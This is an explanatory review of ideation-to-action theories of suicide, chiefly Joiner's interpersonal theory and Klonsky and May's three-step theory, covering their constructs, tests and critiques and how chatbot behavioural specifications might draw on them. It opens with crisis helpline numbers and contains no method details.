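# Ideation-to-action theories of suicide as behavioral specifications for conversational AI

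## What do ideation-to-action theories explain, and why might a chatbot need one?

Anyone who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom, or look up a local line in the Find a Helpline directory.

Ideation-to-action theories of suicide are psychological theories that start from the observation that most people who think about suicide never attempt it. They give one explanation for why a person comes to think about suicide and another for why a person acts on the thought. The approach dates to a 2005 book, and three theories now dominate it. Suicide accounts for more than 720,000 deaths a year worldwide, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. The theories may now have a new use, because people tell chatbots such as ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and the companies that build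 chatbots have to decide in advance how the software should respond.

### How often a thought leads to an attempt

Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life, and ranges from a passive wish to be dead to an active intention. A plan is a specific intention about how to make an attempt. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act of self-injury with "at least some intent to die", a phrase from a survey question in *Initial Suicide‐Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation*. The transition is the move from ideation to an attempt.

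Survey teams turn these definitions into quite different questions. Voss, Ollmann and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, counted only thoughts of killing oneself that had lasted days or weeks. Jollant and Leon's *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population* (2024) used French telephone interviews with a looser question, whether the person had thought about suicide in the last twelve months, with no definition given.

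About one person in ten thinks of suicide at some point in life, according to *The rate of transition to a suicide attempt* (Haregu, Cho and colleagues, 2023). The share in a single year is smaller. Jollant and Leon pooled seven French surveys from 2000 to 2021, with 133,827 respondents, and found that 4.7 percent had thought about suicide in the previous year and 0.5 percent had attempted it. World Health Organization surveys found about 2 percent and 0.3 to 0.4 percent, respectively. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* quotes a recent US figure of 5.2 percent of adults, or about 13.2 million people, with serious thoughts of suicide.

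The transition rate is the share of people with ideation who make an attempt. The first four rows of the table come from Jollant and Leon, who list their own result alongside those of three earlier studies, and the last row comes from Voss and colleagues.

| Population | Period | Transition rate |
|---|---|---|
| French adults, 18–75 | past 12 months, from memory | 7.7% |
| US adults | 12 months of follow-up | 15.7% |
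| Dutch adults | 36 months of follow-up | 12.2% |
| US adult cohort | 156 months of follow-up | 10.3% |
| Dresden residents, 14–21 | lifetime, from memory | 23.9% |

Haregu and colleagues report a still wider range, from 2.6 to 37 percent, across 18 longitudinal studies of people outside clinical care. The rates vary partly because the studies followed different groups. Rates above 20 percent are rare and come from particular groups, including adolescents and army veterans. Follow-up periods also differ, but of the three follow-up studies in the table, the one with the longest period has the lowest rate, so time alone can't explain much. The wording of the question probably matters a good deal. A question that counts any passing thought adds many mildly affected people to the denominator, which lowers the rate.

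A transition rate is also a ratio of two small numbers, so small changes in either one can change it a lot. In France, the attempt rate rose by 0.2 percentage points between 2005 and 2010 while ideation fell by 1.2 points, which produced a significant increase in the transition rate. Across the seven surveys, the transition rate varied between 4.5 and 11.9 percent with no clear trend.

In the Dresden sample, attempts mostly came in the same year as the first suicidal thoughts, which can leave little time to intervene. Voss and colleagues found no association between the duration or frequency of ideation and whether a person went on to attempt suicide. Eight of the 41 young people who had made an attempt reported never having had ideation or a plan. Some of them may have had thoughts too brief to meet the days-or-weeks criterion. Either way, a system that waits for someone to state suicidal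 thoughts will miss some of the people it is meant to help.

### From one scale to two questions

Older theories gave good explanations of why a person might want to die. In 1897, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim pointed to weak ties between a person and society. The psychologist Edwin Shneidman saw unbearable psychological pain as central, while the psychiatrist Aaron Beck emphasized hopelessness. But these theories did not separately explain why, of two people in equal pain, one attempts suicide and the other does not. They implied that an attempt comes when the pain or hopelessness gets bad enough, which places suicidal thoughts and attempts on a single scale.

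Researchers often compared people who had attempted suicide with people who had never considered it, which obscured the difference between factors associated with suicidal thoughts and factors associated with attempts. Such a comparison can show that depression and hopelessness are more common among attempters, but not whether they are associated with the thought or the act. When researchers compared attempters with people who had only thought about suicide, depression, hopelessness and most psychiatric diagnoses distinguished the two groups poorly.

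In *Why People Die by Suicide* (2005), the American psychologist Thomas Joiner argued that a person who wants to die must also have become able to go through with an attempt, because fear and pain hold most people back. In 2014, E. David Klonsky and Alexis May generalized this idea into the ideation-to-action framework. It holds that a theory of suicide should explain suicidal ideation and the transition from ideation to an attempt separately, and that researchers should test such theories by comparing people who have attempted suicide with people who have only thought about it.

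Three theories explain both what leads to suicidal ideation and what leads from ideation to action. In Joiner's interpersonal theory, people want to die when they feel both disconnected from others and a burden on them, but they make a serious attempt only if they also have the capability for suicide, meaning the ability to carry out an attempt. In Rory O'Connor's integrated motivational-volitional model (2011), defeat and entrapment lead to ideation, and other factors, called volitional moderators, govern whether ideation becomes behavior. In Klonsky and May's three-step theory (2015), pain combined with hopelessness produces ideation, which grows strong when the pain outweighs the person's connectedness to people and purposes. Capability again determines whether an attempt follows. Each theory defines several constructs, which are psychological states or conditions that questionnaires measure.

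### Is the separation real?

The evidence that suicidal thoughts and suicidal acts have different causes is weaker than the framework's popularity suggests. Jollant and Leon, who favor the idea, call the evidence weak so far.

Most of that evidence takes the form of odds ratios. The odds of an attempt are the number of people who made one divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio divides the odds among people with some factor by the odds among people without it, and a value of 1 means no association. Suppose 8 in 100 people with ideation who lack some factor attempt suicide. With an odds ratio of 2.6, about 18 in 100 of those with the factor would, so most people with the factor would not attempt suicide, even if the factor sounds alarming.

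In the French data, a previous attempt had an odds ratio of 11.1 for the transition from ideation to attempt, far higher than for any other factor, while current major depression had no significant association with it. This is roughly what the framework predicts, although the surveys included only 537 attempters, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

In *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone*, Chan, Wodchis and colleagues (2025) studied 14,708 people in Ontario, of whom 302 reported ideation alone and 76 reported ideation with a plan or a past-year attempt. The characteristics that distinguished people with ideation from everyone else also distinguished the 76 from the 302. A mood or anxiety disorder, for example, had an odds ratio of 2.9 for ideation and, among people with ideation, 2.3 for a plan or attempt. Chan and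 colleagues read this as a sign of a single continuum, which is the view the framework was meant to replace.

The result is useful evidence, but perhaps weaker than it first appears. The group of 76 mixes people who had only made a plan with people who had made an attempt. The interval around the 2.3 estimate runs from 2.2 to 2.4, which is far too narrow for such a small group. The survey covered age, income, diagnosis and similar factors, so it didn't test burdensomeness, entrapment, capability or any other construct specific to the three theories.

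Both surveys are also cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether a trait came before or after a suicide attempt. If people who have attempted suicide fear death less than people who have only thought about it, the lower fear may have contributed to the attempt, or surviving the attempt may have reduced the fear. *Psychological Risk Factors in the Transition from Suicidal Ideation to Suicidal Behavior*, for example, lists the perception of being a burden and fear of death among possible risk factors, and ends with a call for longitudinal studies because its own design was cross-sectional.

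In a prospective study, researchers measure the factor first and then wait for the outcome. Attempts are rare, so even a large sample may yield few of them. The review *Which youth with suicidal ideation will go on to make a suicide attempt* includes an example from China. Wang (2024) followed 1,407 school pupils aged 13 to 15 and found that childhood maltreatment had an odds ratio of 2.6 for the transition from ideation to attempt. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 6.0, so the true association could be slight or very large.

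A construct can help explain suicide without predicting who will attempt it or when. Even a good cross-sectional study provides evidence mainly about the explanation.

### Why this bears on chatbots

Many people already take their distress to a chatbot. In a 2025 national US survey, 19.2 percent of adolescents and young adults had used one for mental health advice, and most of those users had told nobody, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

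In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health why they had gone to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Most were already in clinical care. Their most common reason was that they did not want to burden other people. This clearly resembles Joiner's theory, though a person's reluctance to trouble a friend is much milder than the belief that the friend would be better off without them.

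The best-known estimate of how often suicide comes up in chatbot conversations is from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

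OpenAI's later posts on the subject, in February and May 2026, contain no newer estimate, and Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) still cite 0.15 percent. But the number of users has changed, to more than 900 million a week according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rate still held, that would mean about 1.35 million people each week. The figure isn't comparable with the yearly survey rates above, because it covers one week and leaves out anyone whose thoughts stayed vague or unspoken.

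A theory might be useful in those vaguer cases. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear ones, such as creative writing about suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another kind of unclear case, in which a request looks ordinary alone but means something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation.

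### What a specification would do with a construct

A behavioral specification is a written rule for what a chatbot should notice, record, ask and do. Suppose a user says on several evenings that their family would have an easier time without them.

- **Notice:** the rule lists such remarks as a signal, meaning something in a conversation that the chatbot could treat as evidence of a construct, here perceived burdensomeness.
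- **Record:** the chatbot keeps a short dated note of the user's words, so that it doesn't treat the third remark as the first.
- **Ask:** it asks plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide.
- **Do:** depending on the answer, it might offer a crisis line, help the user reach someone they trust, and refuse information that could assist an attempt.

Parts of this already exist. OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. ChatGPT also keeps brief factual notes, called "safety summaries", for a limited time.

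A chatbot could use a construct in such a rule to forecast an attempt, understand the person, or choose a reply. Each use requires a different kind of evidence.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of a construct. A test's sensitivity is the share of people who go on to attempt suicide whom it flagged beforehand, and its specificity is the share of people who make no attempt whom it left unflagged. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to make an attempt, which depends heavily on how common attempts are in the group tested. Suppose a test has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Among 100,000 adults, of whom 500 will attempt suicide in a year, it flags 400 of the 500 and 9,950 others, so its positive predictive value is about 4 percent. Among 1,000 people with ideation, of whom 80 will make an attempt, it flags 64 of the 80 and 92 others, and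 the value rises to 41 percent. This higher value is the practical reason to study the transition from ideation to attempt by itself, provided that someone can find a test that accurate for people who already have ideation.

Suicidal ideation is a poor predictor of death by suicide. Jollant and Leon cite a meta-analysis of 71 studies in which its positive predictive value was 0.3 to 3.9 percent and its sensitivity was 22 to 46 percent, so screening for ideation would have missed more than half of the people who died.

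Understanding the person requires evidence that the construct describes what people in this state experience, and that the chatbot has identified it correctly in this user. If the chatbot wrongly tells a grieving user that their trouble is feeling like a burden, the mistake itself does harm.

To show that a construct helps a chatbot choose a reply, a study would have to compare replies that take account of it with replies that don't, and see which ones help. A factor can be useful for prediction but nearly useless for choosing a reply, or the reverse. In the French data, a previous attempt is the best marker of the transition, but because it is in the past, it gives a chatbot little idea of what to talk about tonight. A user's belief that their family would be better off without them might predict very little and still be what the reply most needs to address.

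## How does the interpersonal theory explain suicide attempts, and how has it fared in tests?

*The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) starts from the assumption that people die by suicide "because they can and because they want ...". The paper turned Joiner's 2005 account into four hypotheses and listed findings that would count against each. In the theory, the desire to die comes from thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness, and the ability to act on it is called capability. The theory was meant to explain deaths by suicide and near-lethal attempts, meaning attempts that a person survived only by chance. Most later studies measured a broader outcome.

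### What each construct contains

Thwarted belongingness has two parts, loneliness and a lack of relationships in which people care for each other. Someone in this state might agree with questionnaire items such as "I feel disconnected from other people" or "There are no people I can turn to in times of need". Another item, "I am not a support for others", concerns the care a person gives, so someone whose family looks after them well could still score fairly high. The idea goes back to the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary, who argued in 1995 that people need frequent, pleasant contact with the same individuals in lasting relationships.

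Perceived burdensomeness combines the belief that one is a liability to others with self-hatred. Sample items are "I make things worse for the people in my life" and "I hate myself". Van Orden and colleagues arrived at the construct by looking for what three well-documented risk factors for suicide have in common. They concluded that family conflict, unemployment and physical illness can each make people feel that they are a burden. They think this belief is mistaken in the vast majority of cases and that therapy can change it.

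They also think burdensomeness matters for suicide only when it extends to every important person in someone's life and comes with some self-hatred.

The two states often occur together, with a correlation of 0.58 in one study, but a person can experience one without the other. Van Orden and colleagues imagine a prisoner whose wife and children visit every month. He feels cared about and the visits go well, yet he believes that his imprisonment is too much for his family and that they would be better off if he were gone.

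Researchers usually measure both states with the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire, in which people rate how true each item is for them from 1 to 7. The items begin with "These days", which suits states that change over time. Studies in which people answer questions several times a day confirm that both states rise and fall.

Capability, in the 2010 version, consists of a lowered fear of death and a raised tolerance for physical pain. Van Orden and colleagues argue that people evolved a strong fear of anything that threatens their survival, and that hardly anyone is born with little enough of it to attempt suicide, so the fear has to weaken first. It can weaken through habituation, in which a painful or frightening experience loses its force with repetition. It can also weaken through opponent processes, in which a frightening experience also sets off an opposite reaction, such as relief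 or exhilaration, that grows with each repetition. People who take up a dangerous sport often go through something similar.

A previous suicide attempt is the most direct route to capability. Childhood abuse, combat and exposure to someone else's suicidal behavior are other routes, and planning an attempt in detail may also reduce the fear of making one. Later researchers dropped "acquired" from the construct's name because temperament contributes to it too. People score higher on questionnaires if they say they can bear more pain than others can, and lower if they say the thought of a painful death scares them. Capability isn't a form of distress, and a person can have a lot of it without wanting to die.

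The construct helps explain a pattern that the desire to die does not easily explain by itself. In the United States, women made about three times as many non-fatal attempts as men, but men died by suicide about four times as often. Van Orden and colleagues suggest that women more often want to die, while men more often have experiences that accustom them to pain and fear. The pattern fits the theory, but they knew about it before they wrote their explanation, so it is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

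### Four hypotheses and two interactions

The hypotheses trace a path from passive ideation to a serious attempt:

1. Complete thwarted belongingness, or complete perceived burdensomeness, is enough by itself to cause passive suicidal ideation, such as a wish to be dead.
2. Both states together, when the person believes that neither will ever change, cause an active desire for suicide.
3. That desire becomes an intention when the person also has less fear of death.
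4. A serious attempt is most likely when all of this is present and the person can also tolerate the pain.

The second hypothesis is that hopelessness leads to an active desire for suicide only when it is about belonging and being a burden. Van Orden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a general hopelessness questionnaire flagged about 80 percent of the people who later died by suicide, but also nearly 60 percent of those who made no attempt. They suggest that the questionnaire flags so many people because it covers hopelessness about anything.

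Researchers usually test the theory as two interactions. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Write B for thwarted belongingness, P for perceived burdensomeness and C for capability. The two-way hypothesis concerns ideation:

ideation = a + b₁B + b₂P + b₃(B × P)

The theory predicts that b₃ is greater than zero. If b₃ is zero, the effects of the two states add together. The made-up scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show the difference.

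| State | Ideation if the effects add up | Ideation if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Thwarted belongingness only | 3 | 3 |
| Perceived burdensomeness only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 9 |

In the first column of scores, ending a person's isolation lowers the score by 2 points, whether or not they also feel like a burden. In the second column, it lowers the score by 2 points if the person is only isolated and by 5 if they also feel like a burden. This is why Van Orden and colleagues can say that the absence of either state is likely to save lives.

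The three-way hypothesis predicts that the combined effect of B and P on suicide attempts is larger when capability (C) is high. The test adds the product B × P × C to a model that already contains the three constructs and their pairwise products. Suppose that, among people with low capability, having both states leads to 1 more attempt per 100 people than the sum of their separate effects, and that among people with high capability it leads to 9 more. The three-way interaction is the difference, 8 per 100.

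When researchers analyze real data on attempts, they normally model the logarithm of the odds, so effects that add in the model multiply the odds. Three factors that each double the odds will together multiply them by eight, even if the factors don't interact. If 2 in 100 people with none of the factors attempt suicide, about 14 in 100 with all three will. So a study can find that people with all three factors attempt suicide far more often than anyone else, as the fourth hypothesis predicts, and still not support the idea that the constructs work only in combination.

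The interaction is also hard to detect. If a fifth of a sample scored high on each construct, and the three were unrelated, only 1 person in 125 would score high on all of them. The proportion would be larger in practice because belongingness and burdensomeness are correlated, but a study of a few hundred patients may still include only a few people who score high on all three, who matter most for testing the interaction.

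### What the first decade of tests found

Early results were encouraging. *Suicidal Desire and the Capability for Suicide* (Van Orden and Witte, 2008) reported that the two-way interaction predicted current ideation, and that people with more past attempts had higher capability. *Main Predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory of Suicidal Behavior* (Joiner, Van Orden and colleagues, 2009) reported the first positive test of the full combination. The participants were young adults in a suicidal crisis, some of whom had just made an attempt while others had only thought about it. The three-way interaction distinguished the two groups, even after the researchers controlled for depression and other known risk factors.

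But they used the number of past attempts to stand for capability. A previous attempt is among the best predictors of another, as the French surveys showed. This could be for many reasons besides a reduced fear of death, such as lasting illness. A result that depends on past attempts therefore can't show that capability is what matters.

*A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory*, published by Ma, Batterham and colleagues in 2016, found 66 studies. It counted how many tests reached statistical significance, including only those that adjusted for the theory's other constructs or for mental health measures such as depression.

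| Prediction tested | Significant tests |
|---|---|
| Perceived burdensomeness and ideation | 57 of 69 |
| Thwarted belongingness and ideation | 22 of 55 |
| Both in interaction, and ideation | 8 of 12 |
| Capability and attempts | 5 of 9 |
| All three in interaction, and attempts | 3 of 7 |

Burdensomeness did far better in tests than belongingness. In several studies that included both, only burdensomeness was significantly associated with ideation. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* reports the same pattern with a measure of suicidal behavior risk. Thwarted belongingness was associated with risk on its own, but not once the model included burdensomeness. The interactions distinguish the theory from others, but researchers tested them only 19 times in total, compared with 124 tests of the two states' separate links with ideation.

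The division between the constructs that explain suicidal thoughts and the one that explains attempts did not hold up well either. Under the theory, capability should have little to do with ideation, but 12 of 21 tests found an association between them. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues counted measures that mixed thoughts and attempts as measures of ideation.

Counting significant results is a crude method, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The four tests that found no significant three-way interaction had 181 to 376 participants, which is few for such a test. But one of the three studies that did find it had only 313, so sample size may not fully explain the difference.

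A meta-analysis avoids some of this trouble by pooling effect sizes. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, combined 122 published and unpublished samples. The two-way interaction for ideation and the three-way interaction for the number of past attempts were both statistically significant but modest, and Chu and colleagues concluded that the findings supported the theory. By contrast, the only effect size Ma and colleagues could find for the three-way interaction was about one standard deviation, which is large by the usual convention.

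Chu and colleagues also combined the same variables in ways the theory does not propose, and these combinations predicted suicide risk about as well. This is probably the more damaging result. It suggests that belongingness, burdensomeness and capability are all related to suicide, but gives little reason to prefer Joiner's account of how they combine.

Almost none of this evidence can establish the order of events. Of the 66 studies in the review by Ma and colleagues, 63 were cross-sectional, and the three-way result in the meta-analysis concerns past attempts. The theory implies that an attempt increases capability, so a link between the two does not prove that capability came first.

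### Tests that followed people forward

Four prospective studies have tested whether the theory's constructs predict later attempts. None found support for the three-way interaction, and their results differ on which constructs predict attempts on their own.

| Study | People followed | Follow-up | What predicted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czyz and colleagues | 376 adolescent psychiatric inpatients | 12 months | two or more past attempts |
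| *Relevance of the interpersonal theory of suicide* | adolescent psychiatric inpatients | 90 days | none of the constructs |
| Forkmann and colleagues | 175 adult psychiatric inpatients | 12 months | perceived burdensomeness |
| King and colleagues | 2,009 adolescents from emergency departments | 6 months | thwarted belongingness; painful and provocative events |

In the first of them, *A Prospective Examination of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory of Suicidal Behavior*, Czyz, Berona and King followed American adolescents who had been hospitalized for acute ideation or an attempt. Within three months of discharge, 28 had attempted suicide, and within a year 64 had. Neither belongingness nor burdensomeness predicted these attempts by itself. Over the year, 24 percent of those with two or more past attempts attempted suicide, compared with 14 percent of the rest. Czyz and colleagues attributed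 this difference to capability, but as in Joiner's study, past attempts were their only measure of it.

Two smaller interactions also appeared at three months. Burdensomeness was associated with attempts among boys who had attempted suicide more than once, roughly as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, thwarted belongingness was associated with attempts mainly among girls who had not attempted more than once. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only 28 attempts across both sexes.

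They measured burdensomeness with three items from a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, including "I thought that others would be happier if I was dead". A person who agrees with this has already come close to reporting ideation. Other studies have the same problem, so some of the strong association between burdensomeness and ideation in the literature may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

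*Relevance of the interpersonal theory of suicide in an adolescent psychiatric inpatient population* (2019) found that the theory's constructs were associated with suicidal thoughts and behavior when adolescents entered hospital, but did not predict a suicide attempt or a return to hospital in the next 90 days.

The most careful test of the full theory is *Interpersonal theory of suicide* (Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues, 2020), a German study that recruited 308 adults admitted to psychiatric hospitals after a recent suicide attempt or for severe ideation. Unlike the earlier studies, it used full questionnaires for all three constructs, including one for fear of death and pain tolerance. Of the 175 patients with complete data over 12 months, 43 attempted suicide. The three-way interaction between the constructs did not predict which patients would make an attempt.

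Burdensomeness predicted suicide attempts. Each standard deviation increase in a patient's score was associated with 2.3 times the odds of an attempt (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 3.6). Forkmann and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.73, which means that a randomly chosen patient who went on to attempt suicide would have a higher burdensomeness score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Burdensomeness is therefore a useful predictor, but depression, hopelessness and ideation predict attempts about as well.

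Capability fared worst. Patients who later attempted suicide did not differ from the others in fear of death or pain tolerance, but only on a single item about how capable of suicide they felt. Perhaps people know something about themselves that questions about pain and fear don't measure, although one significant item among several measures could also be due to chance.

The study's limits could partly explain the theory's poor result. The team calculated that it needed 195 patients but ended up with 175. It counted any suicide attempt as an outcome, while the theory is about deaths and near-lethal attempts. Two patients died by suicide before the first follow-up, far too few to analyze. A year is also a long time for states that change from day to day, so someone who felt like a burden in hospital may have felt quite different by the time of an attempt eight months later.

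In *A Prospective Examination of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory of Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*, King, Brent and colleagues (2024) surveyed a much larger sample of 6,448 young people aged 12 to 17 in American emergency departments and followed 2,009 of them for six months. The results supported the first half of the theory. Belongingness, burdensomeness and the interaction between them all predicted suicidal ideation, both at the time of the survey and six months later. This is the best evidence so far that the two states can help explain why people come to think about suicide.

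The results for attempts were more mixed. King and colleagues did not measure capability directly, but grouped the adolescents by their painful and provocative experiences, which the theory regards as the source of capability. These experiences were associated with past attempts and predicted later ones. Of burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness, only burdensomeness was associated with past attempts, and only thwarted belongingness predicted later ones. A researcher with only the first survey would therefore have chosen the wrong one as a warning sign of later attempts.

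The theory also doesn't explain why belongingness predicted attempts in this study. It holds that low belongingness leads to attempts through the desire to die, so belongingness should predict little once ideation is held constant, and King and colleagues had adjusted for ideation at the first survey. One possible explanation is that lonely adolescents became more suicidal during the following months, which a single early measurement of ideation would miss.

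A chatbot that responded with concern only when a user showed signs of all three constructs would be relying on the part of the theory with the least support. Even the positive findings may not carry over to people who have never sought help, because the participants in all four studies were already in a hospital or an emergency department.

### Is the theory too simple?

In *The emperor's new clothes?* (2020), Heidi Hjelmeland and Birthe Loa Knizek object to the whole approach, arguing that the theory is too simple and neglects the context of people's lives. The theory can account for debt, discrimination or a violent marriage only through their effect on a few inner states. Forkmann and colleagues cite the critique when they suggest that no single account will fit every subgroup and culture.

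Czyz and colleagues describe a community study in which the combination of thwarted belongingness and burdensomeness was associated with more suicidal ideation among adults in their twenties and sixties, but less among those in their forties. The researchers did not test whether the age groups differed significantly, so this result is only suggestive. Many of the studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed also had narrow samples, relying on American students who were mostly white and female.

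Van Orden and colleagues had answered part of this objection ten years before. They wanted a short list of causes because long ones are hard to refute, since a model with enough risk factors can explain any suicide after the fact. They also thought the theory accounted for circumstances. Studies disagree about whether unemployment raises the risk of suicide, and the theory suggests this is because losing a job is dangerous only for people it leaves feeling like a liability. That seems an advantage over a list that simply includes unemployment. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person in this position may need money as much as a change of belief.

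Their other answer is that the theory's conditions are sufficient for suicidal behavior but not necessary, so people may also come to it in other ways. They leave open whether suicide is one thing or many. Not requiring the conditions makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because a person who dies by suicide without ever feeling like a burden is no longer a counterexample. They are not entirely consistent, because elsewhere in the paper they write as if nobody could make a lethal attempt without first losing some of the fear.

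Defenders can also say that the theory has not been fully tested. Most studies leave out hopelessness about the two states, although the second hypothesis depends on it. According to *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a systematic review of ideation-to-action theories, no study of adolescents has tested the whole model, and Joiner and colleagues themselves called for such a test in 2021. Hopelessness might well matter, because in a community study of 6,133 adults that Ma and colleagues describe, the interaction between belongingness and burdensomeness was no longer significant in the full sample once the model included their joint interaction with hopelessness. But a complete test would have to examine a four-way interaction using measurements taken shortly before a rare event, and it would need a far larger sample than any of the prospective studies has had.

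## How does the three-step theory explain suicide attempts, and how has it fared in tests?

The three-step theory keeps Joiner's idea that a person has to be able to go through with an attempt, but it explains the desire to die differently. *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)* (Klonsky and May, 2015) uses only four factors: pain, hopelessness, connectedness and capability. The first two steps explain suicidal ideation and how strong it becomes, and the third explains the transition to an attempt.

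### From pain to an attempt

Klonsky and May base the first step on conditioning research, which shows that people do less of whatever brings punishment. They argue that daily pain in effect punishes a person for living and so weakens the wish to live. The source of the pain should not matter, because punishments as different as a loud noise, a foul smell and exclusion from a group all discourage behavior. Illness, loneliness, humiliation and the sense of being a burden can all lead to ideation, so Joiner's two states are two of many sources of pain.

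The theory holds that people consider suicide only when they feel both pain and hopelessness. Someone in pain who expects it to ease will work toward that better future. As an example of hopelessness without pain, Klonsky and May imagine a graduate with poor grades and no career plans who has moved back in with her parents. She may well feel hopeless about her future, but if her days are comfortable and she enjoys her time with friends, the theory predicts that she won't consider suicide.

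The second step depends on connectedness, which is attachment to people, roles or purposes that keeps a person invested in living. Ideation stays moderate while connectedness exceeds the pain, as in the thought "sometimes I think I might be better off dead", but becomes an active desire to die when the pain is greater.

Connectedness in the three-step theory is broader than belongingness in the interpersonal theory. A man with no close friends who lives for his work would score low on belongingness but could still be well connected. In Joiner's interpersonal theory, a lack of belonging causes ideation. Klonsky and May accept that it can add to a person's pain, but think that many people develop ideation without it and that many disconnected people never develop ideation. In their theory, connectedness mainly keeps existing ideation from growing, so it should matter most to people who are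 already in pain and hopeless.

The three steps can be written as rules:

1. If a person is in pain and has no hope that it will ease, they think about suicide. If either condition is missing, they don't.
2. If they think about suicide and their pain exceeds their connectedness, the ideation becomes strong. Otherwise it stays moderate.
3. If the ideation is strong and their capability is high enough, they attempt suicide. Otherwise they don't.

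A hypothetical woman, Ruth, has a back injury that leaves her in constant pain. At first she expects an operation to help, so she does not think about suicide. The operation fails, her doctors have nothing else to offer, and she starts to think that she would be better off dead. Her thoughts stay passive because she is bringing up a grandson who needs her. When he moves away, her pain is no worse than before, but it now exceeds her connectedness and she wants to die. But she is very afraid of dying and has no access to means, so the theory predicts no attempt. If either changed, she would be in more danger even if she felt no worse. Better pain treatment, a believable reason for hope or regular visits from her grandson could each make her safer.

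The rules are hard to test as written. The second compares two quantities that have no common unit, so researchers convert each score into standard deviations from the sample's average and subtract:

D = z(pain) − z(connectedness)

A positive D means a person is further above average in pain than in connectedness. The same answers could therefore give a positive D among students and a negative one among psychiatric patients, whose average pain is higher. Klonsky and May also don't say how much capability is enough to satisfy the third rule. If every attempt counts as proof that the person had enough, no attempt could contradict the rule.

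The theory's idea of pain is also very broad. The review *Psychological pain and suicidal behavior* objects that the theory does not define pain strictly, so it overlaps with most mental disorders, general distress and burdensomeness. This breadth is partly deliberate. In *Toward a parsimonious understanding of suicide*, Klonsky (2018) argues that any risk factor matters only through its effect on the theory's four factors. One of his examples is neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, which one study linked to more ideation but, among people with ideation, to fewer past attempts. Klonsky explains this by saying that neuroticism increases pain but makes the fear of death harder to overcome. But if the study had found more attempts, the theory could have explained that too, by saying that the extra pain made the ideation stronger.

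### Tests of the first two steps

Klonsky and May first tested the theory in an online survey of 910 US adults, which recruited extra people with a history of ideation or attempts. Pain, hopelessness and their interaction explained 41 percent of the variation in current ideation scores, compared with 30 percent for thwarted belongingness, burdensomeness and their interaction. All 12 participants with severe ideation scored above the sample's median on both pain and hopelessness, compared with only 31 percent of participants overall.

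But the interaction contributed only 3 of the 41 percentage points. Most of the result comes from people with more pain or more hopelessness also having more ideation, which Shneidman and Beck would have expected. Klonsky and May note that ideation was negligible among people who were high on only pain or only hopelessness. That fits the first rule, although people high on both probably also had higher scores on each.

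The comparison with Joiner's interpersonal theory isn't quite fair because, like most tests of that theory, it left out hopelessness about belonging and being a burden. The three-step theory's advantage also shrank in later studies. In a survey of 665 British students, Dhingra, Klonsky and Tapola (2018), *An empirical test of the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of suicide*, found that the three-step theory explained 56 percent of the variance in suicidal desire and the interpersonal theory 49 percent. Tsai, Lari and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of Suicide in a Prospective Study*, found 68 percent for the three-step theory and 62 percent for the interpersonal theory among Canadian psychiatric inpatients. They also cite a survey of Chinese students in which the two theories did about equally well.

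The British results also conflicted with part of the second step. In the American survey, low connectedness correlated with ideation at 0.36 among people high in both pain and hopelessness, but at only 0.14 among everyone else. In the British survey, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.41. Connectedness seemed to protect everyone about equally, which is closer to what Joiner's theory predicts. Dhingra and colleagues offer two possible explanations: students may have unusually many social ties, and the questionnaire covered only relationships with other people.

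Pachkowski, Hewitt and Klonsky, in *Examining Suicidal Desire Through the Lens of the Three-Step Theory* (2021), used five questionnaires about connectedness in a survey of 487 adults aged 35 to 90 in the Vancouver area. The correlation between connectedness and suicidal desire was −0.47 among people high on both pain and hopelessness and −0.17 among the rest, which again matched the theory. (The signs are negative because higher scores meant more connectedness.) But all five questionnaires still covered only connectedness to other people, so the study didn't test whether a job or a sense of purpose protects in the same way. The weaker correlation is also less informative than it looks, because people who aren't high on both pain and hopelessness have hardly any suicidal desire for connectedness to reduce.

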